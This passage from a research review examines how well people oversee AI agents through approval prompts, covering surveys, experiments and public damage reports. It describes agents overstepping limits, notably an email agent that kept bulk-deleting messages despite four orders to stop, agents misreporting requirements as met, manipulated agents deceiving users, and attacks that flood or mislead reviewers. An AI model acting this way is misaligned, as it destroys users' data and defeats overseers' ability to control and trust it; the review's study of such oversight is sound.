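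Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and compared how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work with their use of safeguards such as restricted access. None of the 110 comparisons showed a significant relationship. If experienced users had replaced approval with other forms of control, those who gave agents more autonomy should have relied more on these safeguards. More autonomy did go with more frequent approval without close review, in 48 of 77 comparisons.

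However, 57% of these developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Wu and colleagues suggest that such people may pay less attention to approval requests because they are already monitoring the work, but leave this question to later research. To answer it, researchers would need to know which interventions stopped a harmful action and whether they came in time.

### What practitioners say they do

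In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one description of their behaviour.

| Answer | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Reads permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Checks which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
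| Looks harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |
| Looks harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |
| Is more careful at work than on personal projects | 30.8% |

People therefore report paying closer attention to riskier requests, much as the reading rule recommends. Most also said they were more willing to grant access that seemed limited, with 98.1% saying so about read-only requests and 82.2% about requests in an isolated environment. One interviewee described asking for the reason when an agent asked to delete something, and preferred to do the deletion by hand if it was justified.

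The interviews also show why people stop taking such care. One practitioner said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Another described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding to read nothing and only test whether the result ran. This problem differs from habituation because a programmer with a deadline may skip even the first prompt of the day, and a redesigned dialog would not give them more time.

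The answers also depend on the question. When Salerno and colleagues asked about attention to permissions in general, 70.1% said they paid close attention, but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. Some respondents may watch for particular kinds of request without reading each one, and others may think of themselves as careful without remembering how they handled recent prompts. A survey records what people believe they do, and people who have stopped noticing a dialog cannot easily report that. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a planted dangerous command, but a survey could not show how many would have called themselves careful.

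Wu and colleagues asked more specifically how often developers approved each of seven types of action without close review. Most (64%) often did so for at least one type. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other outside services. This again suggests that developers adjust their review somewhat to the risk. But approving without close review can be reasonable when an action is familiar and harmless, so these percentages do not measure mistakes.

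Developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four types of risky action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. It is equally possible that people who like to check details tend both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely.

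Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The result gives little support to the idea that warning developers about the risks would be enough to make them review actions carefully, though it doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless.

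When developers were asked why they had stepped in while an agent was working, they most often said that it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%). About half (51%) had intervened because it changed more than they had asked for, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. These answers support treating many refusals and plan rejections as disagreements about the work, although developers do sometimes intervene over danger.

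Both research groups recruited volunteers, partly through social media, so people with strong views about agents may be overrepresented. Wu and colleagues also discarded most of their 583 submissions, many because people finished too quickly to have answered carefully.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same about administrator rights. Respondents can keep to these limits only if they notice when a request crosses them.

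### Public reports of damage

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. The reports involve 13 products and date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub's issue pages, where users report software problems. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe weaknesses not shown to cause damage. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to develop their categories, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

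Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the action went ahead on automatic approval, typically because the user had switched off the prompts. In 31, the prompt lacked the information needed for a sensible decision. Six reports must fall into both categories, since the two counts add up to 111.

One example of an uninformative prompt is a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code the file contains. In another case, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The permission prompt displayed a long chain of shell commands and included an option to allow future uses of `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly, without asking. To judge that request, the user had to work out what the commands would do and consider every later edit the rule would allow.

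Slower buttons or changing colours would not help in these cases, because users don't know what the command will do to the files. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes for later review, so they too have an interest in showing that existing prompts fail, but readers can judge their examples on their merits.

They conclude that too many uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. This is plausible and agrees with what practitioners say in interviews, but the counts alone do not establish it. They show how many reports involved automatic approval, not how many prompts the user had seen before choosing it. User review was also a less common factor than the agent's errors (168 reports) or failures in the surrounding software's safeguards (218).

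The reports don't show how dangerous it is to switch off prompts, because nobody knows what share of all sessions ran without them. Automatic approval appears in 80 of 290 reports, or 28%. If a quarter of all sessions ran without prompts, as in Anthropic's more recent figures for Claude Code, 28% would be only slightly more than expected if prompts made no difference. If only 5% of sessions ran without them, 28% would suggest a much higher risk. Neither comparison is reliable, because the reports cover many products over two years.

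The kinds of harm people report are also unrepresentative. A user who loses a whole drive is likely to complain, while someone whose password has leaked may not know it. Among the reports that record whether the user noticed the harm, 83% describe users who noticed at once, 10% users who found out later, and 8% users who did not know until security researchers revealed the case. Successful refusals are missing too, because a user who stops a harmful command has no damage to report.

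### Grading real sessions afterwards

Anthropic also graded real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database.

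Sessions under manual approval sometimes end in serious harm, but the user may not have clicked "allow" on the harmful action. Many users have broad standing rules, so some of these actions may have run without a prompt. People who chose manual approval may also have been doing riskier work.

Like the public reports, this comparison lacks a denominator. Anthropic does not give the share of sessions flagged in each mode, so its percentages cannot show which form of approval let through more harm overall. If the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, for example, serious harm would appear in about 63 manual sessions and 72 automated ones per 100,000 of each, which would reverse the ranking.

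## Experiments on people approving agents' actions

Few experiments have measured how often people catch problems when approving AI agents' actions, and the results range from about one in seven to more than half.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and published the results in August 2026. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

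Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

The software reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the reviewer had allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, raising the share stopped by just over half a percentage point compared with the reviewer alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked and 5% of those it missed, so the commands the reviewer missed also seem to have been harder for people to catch.

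The test environment held nothing that belonged to the testers, so they had little to lose and, by the reading rule, little reason to read the prompts. Some may have noticed the command and approved it because they assumed nothing in a test environment could do real harm, like the people who felt safe clicking through browser warnings in a laboratory. Anthropic does not report asking the testers whether they did.

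Other features of the test should have made the command easier to catch. People who know they are being evaluated have a reason to be careful. The command also replaced an unrelated request, so it may have stood out more than a dangerous step that follows naturally from an agent's work.

Planting a single command shows how people respond to the first danger they meet. But one answer per person doesn't show whether about one tester in seven is always careful or every tester is careful about one time in seven. A company could address the first problem by choosing careful reviewers, but not the second.

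Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's catch rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users refuse 3% of all permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts about as often, by the end they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones.

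Habituation would explain this fall, but so would learning that dangerous commands are rare. Suppose a tester starts with no idea how common they are and relies only on the prompts seen so far. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next prompt is harmful is 1 in 7 after five harmless prompts and 1 in 52 after fifty. If approving a harmful command is as bad as refusing a harmless one, the best threshold for refusing, expressed as a likelihood ratio of harmful to harmless, rises from 6 to 51.

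It is also possible that nobody became less careful. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the length of each session or the position of the planted command. If testers worked at their own pace, those who clicked through quickly would have been more likely to reach fifty prompts. Suppose careful testers catch 25% of dangerous commands and hurried ones catch 5%, and these rates stay the same throughout a session. If 60% of the testers who met the command early were careful, and none of those who met it late were, the catch rate would fall from 17% to 5% even though nobody's behaviour changed. Placing the command at random would have ruled this out only if every tester had also answered the same number of prompts.

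### When the agent misleads its user

People can recognize a clearly dangerous command by reading it, but an agent that an attacker has tampered with may produce work that looks normal. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice the tampering. Their 303 participants each completed three tasks with an agent, such as choosing the best job candidate or replying to emails. In every task, the researchers had manipulated the agent to mislead the person, for example by giving biased advice or leaking private information.

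Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. Some got a static notice at the start, and others got a small reminder beside each of the agent's answers. The rest got an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious, and they had to acknowledge it before continuing. The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

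| Warning | All participants | IT and coding professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static notice | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Persistent reminder | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Three-quarters of participants noticed nothing unusual even when an alert stopped their work. With the static notice, only 2.7% both noticed something unusual and could describe what had gone wrong. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's absorption in the task, and one participant reported being "more focused on solving problems". *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes a similar narrowing of attention, and greater mental effort, among people overseeing agents that operated a screen.

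Every task contained a deception, so the low rates cannot be due to deception being rare in the experiment. But participants did not know that every task contained one, and 97% had said beforehand that they trusted AI systems at least moderately to complete tasks accurately. They may have expected, from daily life, that agents rarely mislead anyone.

Nobody had to approve or refuse anything, so these percentages do not show how often people would have stopped the attack. Someone might notice a problem and accept the work anyway, or feel unsure for a reason unrelated to the attack. The paper gives the group sizes as about 100 people per warning in the text but 183, 60 and 60 in the tables. With either set of sizes, the alert's lead over the reminder is too small to be reliable, but its lead over the static notice is much larger.

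The results are only weak evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion that expertise can make people more vulnerable, though they also give no sign that technical work protected people. In the two coding tasks, the professionals noticed 0% and 9.1% of the deceptions, compared with 8.1% and 13.5% for other participants. The gaps are small. With the static notice, roughly 5 of 69 professionals noticed a deception overall, compared with 11 of 114 others. The researchers also gave the specialised tasks to people with relevant backgrounds, so the overall rates partly compare different tasks.

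The alert helped most when the agent wrote cover letters or searched the web. Compared with the static notice, it raised the share of people who noticed a problem from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches. The share rose only from 7.9% to 15% for travel planning and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues suggest that people could check a letter or a search result quickly, but that checking an itinerary or an email took more work than they could manage.

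This agrees with the reading rule, since an interruption does not make verification easier. But the researchers did not separately measure how hard verification was, and the tasks differed in other ways. If 60 people saw the alert, about 20 of them did each task, and 15% of one such group would be three people.

Many participants who missed the deception trusted AI more after the experiment, and this was more common among those who had seen reminders or alerts. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". People who missed the deception despite the alert also rated the experience more pleasant than those who noticed something (4.59 out of 5, compared with 3.96). They may have taken the warnings as proof that the system was protecting them. An approval prompt could likewise reassure people that the agent is under control without leading them to check more.

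Trust during the task better predicted who would notice deceptions. People who placed little trust in the agent's output noticed 23% of them, compared with 7% for those with more trust. However, participants rated their trust after seeing the output, so noticing a problem may have lowered their trust.

Li and colleagues also argue that people knew which tasks were risky but failed to act on that knowledge. Participants rated the deception in a medical task as the most serious but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. The published questionnaire weakens this argument because, in its worked example, the question about seriousness comes with a description of the manipulation. Participants may therefore have recognised the risk only after it was described to them.

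### Looking without finding the fault

People can check an agent's work and still miss what is wrong with it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed 36 people through six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Smart glasses recorded where they looked, and software logged what they typed and which tests they ran. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed an automatic check in two others. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which the check did not catch.

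Participants decided when the finished code was ready to hand over, so they were judging completed work, not giving permission in advance. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how confident people feel and how thoroughly they think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is what they do, such as inspecting code or running tests. Effective oversight is finding the defect and fixing it.

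Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Even when people failed, they had usually done some checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they made at least one check beyond the automatic one. In 40, they tested a risk that the task's requirements raised, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 tasks and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by different routes.

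In one task, an agent had to write a program that added up a member's charges. Its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. To choose that test, a person had to consider that the code might mishandle refunds.

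Eye movements did not reliably show who would find a defect. Across all participants, those who found a defect moved their eyes less, but the pattern disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures.

Time spent on the task was more informative. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Their hands were also idle for a larger share of the time when they fixed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the five-minute difference overstates how much longer they spent checking.

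Programming skill did help here. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. These results may differ from those of Li and colleagues because participants here needed the skill that the researchers had asked about, while an IT job gives little help with a misleading travel plan.

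After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but chose more relevant ones and understood the results better. Practice and suspicion may each explain some of this improvement. One participant who had failed a task concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions".

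A visible failure may make people more careful only until the agent next completes a task correctly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect is uncertain.

### A better display and misplaced confidence

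A clearer account of the agent's steps might help people who struggle to choose the right check. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its actions alongside screenshots.

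In one task from the opening study, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the child's ticket price, so it used an estimate, and only three participants noticed.

The researchers then tested different summaries of the agent's work. People identified 39% of wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so this comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a process can look reasonable and still include a mistake.

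For the final study, the researchers made a new display that linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the relevant screenshots and text. Each participant judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9% with the original display to 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two correct judgements out of 48. Average confidence rose from 4.17 to 4.60 on a seven-point scale.

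The paper's averages for each type of answer imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole improvement in correct judgements came from correct answers, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the original display and none with the new one. People who did reject a wrong answer took about 40 seconds less to do so with the new display.

Among people who accepted a wrong answer, confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82, while it fell slightly among those who accepted a correct one. With so few participants, the size of the rise is very uncertain. A likely cause is that the display put a green tick beside every requirement the agent had reported as met, including some it had not met, which can make an agent's mistakes look verified. The researchers had prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account.

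### How far prevalence explains the catch rates

Two other experiments asked people to approve or refuse individual actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had one group decide on each of the agent's 18 actions in a simulated day, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* studied approval displays, including a plain prompt, and half of the requests in that study were unsafe.

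| Experiment | Share of requests that were harmful | Catch rate | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted command in a coding session | One request per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Simulated day, every action approved by hand | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Plain prompt | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |

The catch rate was lowest in the experiment where harmful requests were rarest, as the prevalence effect predicts. Visual search experiments give a rough idea of how much rarity could explain. In those by Wolfe and colleagues, misses rose from 7% to 30% as targets became rarer. If sensitivity stayed the same, people's threshold moved by about 0.95 standard deviations. The same shift would reduce the plain prompt's catch rate from 45% to about 14%, almost exactly the rate among Anthropic's testers, and the simulated day's from 59.6% to about 24%.

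On this estimate, rarity could explain the whole gap in one comparison and about three-quarters of it in the other. The close match with 14% is partly luck, because the size of the shift varies between experiments. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports a smaller shift, with people finding 58% of targets at 50% prevalence and 40% at 10%. A shift of that size would put the plain prompt's catch rate at about 28%, though harmful requests were probably rarer than 10% in most of the testers' sessions.

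The estimate also depends on how often testers refused harmless requests. These false refusals should fall along with catches, as false alarms do in the studies that *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews. With the plain prompt, participants had a d′ of about 1.3. If Anthropic's testers were equally good at recognising danger and had only raised their threshold for refusing, they should have refused about 0.9% of harmless requests. If they refused 3%, their d′ was about 0.8, and rarity alone would not explain the result. If they refused 13.6%, they could not tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the testers' false-refusal rate.

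The prevalence of harmful requests does not explain the difference in catch rates between the other two experiments. Harmful requests were less common in the simulated day than with the plain prompt, yet people caught a larger share of them. Catch rates also varied widely within each experiment while prevalence stayed the same. In Yan's experiment, 12% of people refused to let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 79% refused to let it post publicly that they were travelling. In the other experiment, the catch rate rose from 45% with the plain prompt to 76% with the most effective display.

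The kind of harm accounts for some of this variation. Yan counted approval of an unrequested phone call to confirm a flight as a failure because the call went beyond the task, though many people would welcome it. When that call is excluded, people in the group that reviewed every action caught 68% of the remaining overreach. The command in Anthropic's experiment was clearly dangerous, which should have raised the testers' catch rate, yet their rate was lower.

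The tasks also differed. In the two experiments with higher catch rates, the participants' main task was judging the agent's actions, and they made 12 or 18 decisions. Anthropic's testers were in the middle of coding work, and some had already answered more than 50 prompts. Yan's participants read descriptions in everyday language and had just answered questions about which kinds of action they wanted an agent to take, which may have made them more alert. Interruption, habituation and harder wording could each have lowered the testers' catch rate, even if rarity had no effect.

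To isolate the effect of prevalence, researchers would have to show people the same requests at different frequencies. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* did this with mammograms. It reports that clinicians missed breast cancers when 1% of cases contained one, but found the same cancers when half the cases did. The clinicians saw the low-prevalence images during what they believed was their ordinary work and the others in an obvious experiment, which should, if anything, have made them more careful with the rare cancers. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* recommends varying prevalence in future studies of approval prompts.

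## How far consent research predicts approval of AI agents

Research on contracts, cookie banners and warnings suggests that people who approve an agent's actions will read less as prompts accumulate, miss rare dangers, answer differently when the prompt design changes, and overestimate how carefully they check. The direct evidence on agents contradicts none of these predictions, but it supports some much better than others.

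### Scoring the predictions

Scrutiny seems to fall with repetition, although the cause is unsettled. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, and *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports a similar decline among people who review code written by agents. Over time, they approved more of it and made 28% fewer comments. Reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

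The study favours habituation as the explanation, on the grounds that reviewers who had learned to trust the agent would have inspected its code as closely as before. But by the reading rule, someone with good reason to trust the agent should inspect less, and reviewers would also have less to comment on if the code had improved.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both called approval fatigue a core vulnerability in their replies to a US government consultation. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) assumes in its mathematical model that reviewers tire. Neither paper measures how fast real people tire.

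The prediction about rare harms fits the evidence but still needs a proper test. People caught the smallest share of dangerous requests in the experiment that planted only one per session, but that experiment differed from the others in several ways. Rarity also can't be the whole problem, because players of an online game about approving agents' commands missed one threat in three, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, even though they presumably expected some threats.

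No experiment described here altered approval prompts the way researchers altered cookie banners, such as by hiding the refuse button or ticking a box in advance. The catch rate in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* depended heavily on the display, but every alternative to the plain prompt also gave people more information.

Yan comes closer to isolating the effect of design, because every participant who saw a given request read the same description of it. One group first set standing rules for four kinds of action. They saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask" for that kind of action; otherwise the action went ahead or was stopped automatically. These participants approved 67% of the prompts for actions beyond the task, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action. Some of the gap could be because people who had chosen "never" saw no prompts for that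 kind of action. But even if the group with rules would have refused every action that their rules settled without a prompt, they would still have approved 54%. The design around a prompt can evidently change how people answer it, even when the wording stays the same.

There is fairly strong evidence that people overrate how well they check AI output. Before the experiment by Li and colleagues, about 76% of participants said they often checked AI output, and 75% felt confident that they could spot problems with it. Yet hardly any of those who saw the static notice could say what the agent had done wrong. People with bad experiences of AI reported checking more than others, but they were almost as confident (3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.11).

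One participant trusted the AI with the logic and checked only for simple syntax errors. Someone who checks this way can do so often and never find an attack hidden in a document, so these figures are better evidence of overconfidence than of carelessness. Yan's participants likewise reported similar levels of control under all three permission systems, although the systems differed by about 20 percentage points in the share of unwanted actions they stopped.

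### How an agent's request differs from a consent dialog

Anyone who rejects a website's terms loses the service, whereas an agent's user can refuse one step and suggest another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also hand an action back to a person, who can change its details before it runs. Being able to refuse a single step should make refusals more common than they are with contracts, just as people refused more app permissions once they could keep the app. It also makes an informed "yes" better evidence of what someone wants, because they could have said no without losing much.

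An agent's request also comes from a task the user chose and wants finished, while a cookie banner asks for something that mainly benefits the website. Li and colleagues argue that people who delegate a task stop asking "Is this safe?" and start asking "Is this done?" That should raise approval rates, but it should also make more of the approvals correct, so a high approval rate is weaker evidence of careless consent for an agent than for a cookie banner.

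Someone who always rejects tracking can answer every cookie banner without reading it and still get what they want. Giving the same answer to every agent command doesn't work, because the same button can authorise listing files or deleting them. New text might hold people's attention better than a familiar banner, but students in the three-week app-store experiment refused fewer risky apps as the weeks passed, even though the permission lists varied.

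Agents can also cause much larger losses than cookie consent. For most people, the choice on a single cookie banner was worth a few cents. Zhong and colleagues studied 207 reports of agents causing damage or of demonstrated attacks. In 42%, the harm extended beyond the agent's project to system files, personal documents or passwords. Among the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved a permanent loss, though public reports probably overrepresent serious cases.

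Under the reading rule, people have more reason to read when the possible losses are larger, but only if they would bear those losses themselves. People who accept a bad contract mostly harm themselves, whereas people who approve an agent's action can harm others, for example by letting it publish customers' records. Research on contracts therefore provides little evidence of how carefully people protect others.

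Some of these differences should make people more careful and others less so. Consent research therefore gives us reason to expect that scrutiny will weaken, but we can't use it to estimate how many dangerous commands a programmer will approve.

### When reading the prompt is not enough

The students who joined NameDrop could have found the clause about their first-born child by reading the terms, but someone who carefully reads an agent's request may still miss the harm because it depends on something the prompt doesn't show.

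Suppose someone asks an agent to get a quote for a new kitchen. To work out the budget, the agent copies a bank statement into a folder called "Kitchen", which already holds the floor plan. Later it asks, "Share the folder 'Kitchen' with the builder?" The person wants the builder to have the floor plan, so they say yes, and the builder receives the bank statement too. Copying the statement was harmless on its own, and sharing the folder would have been harmless without the statement in it, but together the two steps break the obvious rule that bank details stay private.

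Rereading the question would not help, because the person would have to open the folder or remember what the agent did earlier, and nothing in the question indicates that they should. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the plain prompt left out the details of the action, the rule that applied and the earlier steps. People may have approved some of the dangerous requests there because they lacked information, rather than because they weren't paying attention.

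Facts about the person's computer can matter as much as the agent's earlier steps. One example on scalex.dev is an agent's request to read the settings file for the user's command line. Many people keep access keys for online services in that file, so approving the request would expose their keys. The request is much less risky for people who store their keys elsewhere. Players disagreed about several prompts of this kind, and the game's developer accepts that they were ambiguous.

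An attacker can make the problem worse by influencing what the reviewer reads. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates two such attacks. One wears reviewers down with requests, and the other shows them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. Reading that summary more closely could even increase a reviewer's confidence.

### The deleted emails

An installer's code pauses the installation at the licence screen until someone clicks. People can also ask an agent, in ordinary language, to check with them before it acts. If no code enforces that request, it works only as long as it stays in the model's context and the model follows it.

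Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost emails in February 2026 while using OpenClaw, an agent that can manage a person's inbox and calendar. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue describes telling the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and adding "don't action until I tell you to".

The instruction to wait had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software condenses the earlier part of a session to fit the amount of text a model can handle at once. By Yue's account, the instruction was lost during compaction.

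The agent began deleting emails in bulk. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes Yue sent three messages telling it to stop, but it carried on. Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer that controlled it.

This was not a case of approval fatigue, because no prompt appeared for Yue to click through, and Yue noticed the problem and objected quickly. Both the original instruction and the orders to stop were only messages to the model. If the software itself had blocked deletions until Yue approved them, losing the instruction would not have mattered.

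Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports of other users' agents failing to follow an explicit instruction. In 38 the agent ignored the instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the text available to the model, with some reports in both groups. A model that followed instructions more reliably would help with the first problem but not the second.

### Who answers for a reflexive "yes"

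Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". That description is generous to the agent, which had disobeyed Yue four times. People often blame the person nearest to a machine when it goes wrong, and in this case Yue accepted the blame.

Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

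One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, when the reactor was losing it. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to considering their mistakes separately from the control room's design and the managers' neglect of maintenance.

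Tesla's 2015 plan for automatic lane changes is closer to an approval prompt. The car would choose when to change lanes, and the driver would "sign off" by clicking the turn signal. Elish compares this with American aviation law, which holds the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft even though automation does much of the flying.

Operators are not always blamed when a machine causes harm. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered. The technicians could not see the fault, and the manufacturer was blamed. Someone who approves an AI agent's action has a weaker defense against blame than those technicians, because the prompt gives them some information, even if it omits the important fact, and a log records their approval.

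There is still a good case for asking for a human signature, because it shows who made the decision and gives that person a chance to refuse. Elish concedes that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because society can't hold a machine to account in a way that serves justice. If nobody signs, a company may find it easier to blame the algorithm, which the researcher Kate Crawford, quoted by Ahmed, calls "accountability laundering".

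The threat of blame may also make people more careful. In the bonus experiment described earlier, people accepted fewer bad messages when they could lose money. But those participants could see the name that identified a message as bad. The person in the kitchen example would not have known what was in the folder, even under threat of blame.

It makes sense, then, to separate who authorised an action from who deserves blame for it. A programmer who approves a command plainly labelled as deleting the live customer database bears much of the responsibility, even if the click was a reflex. The homeowner bears little, because the agent put the statement in the folder and its developer decided what the prompt would show. An employer who expects someone to answer hundreds of prompts a day on a tight deadline shares the blame for the reflex. Crawford wants companies to make the whole chain of an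 agent's actions auditable. Without such a record, investigators could hardly tell these cases apart.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

How much blame a person deserves depends partly on whether they could recognise the danger. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that working with agents erodes this ability.

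In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. An agent's user also has to do their own work while following a fast stream of plans, commands and results. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people in this position gradually lose familiarity with the work and the habit of questioning it.

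They add that training could make the decline worse. Developers often train and evaluate their systems on people's reactions. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals could teach agents to write confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would be even easier to approve without thinking.

Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility they have not observed. Much of their evidence for declining skill comes from other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts, and research on tasks such as writing essays with a language model. This evidence makes the argument plausible, but a direct test would have to follow the same people for months and measure how well they judge agents' actions.

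Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts, and the person has to authorise each step of a plan already under way. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that explanations can help, but note that people rarely study them closely and that the explanations may be wrong.

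A more serious reply is that people who check less may be using their time well, and that software can take over the checking they do badly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, and readily accepted its output when little depended on it. Anthropic's automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did, and its detection rate showed no sign of falling over time. If software screens the routine commands, it matters less that people have stopped reading them.

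But some participants in the same study had not noticed at the time that they were checking less, and one said their coding skills were "getting rusty". Anthropic still wants people to review high-stakes changes, which is where they most need the skills that Mitchell and colleagues expect them to lose.

The two sides agree on a good deal. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks and want to save people's attention for decisions that need human judgement. They further demand that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. Otherwise, a company could automate nearly all its approvals and find that nobody on its staff understands the few that remain.

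## Changes to the prompt that have been tested

Even if software takes over most approvals, people will still have to answer some prompts. Designers can change what those prompts show and how much work it takes to say yes. Several of these changes make people refuse more often, but fewer experiments have tested whether people refuse the requests they should.

### A safe default and a harder override

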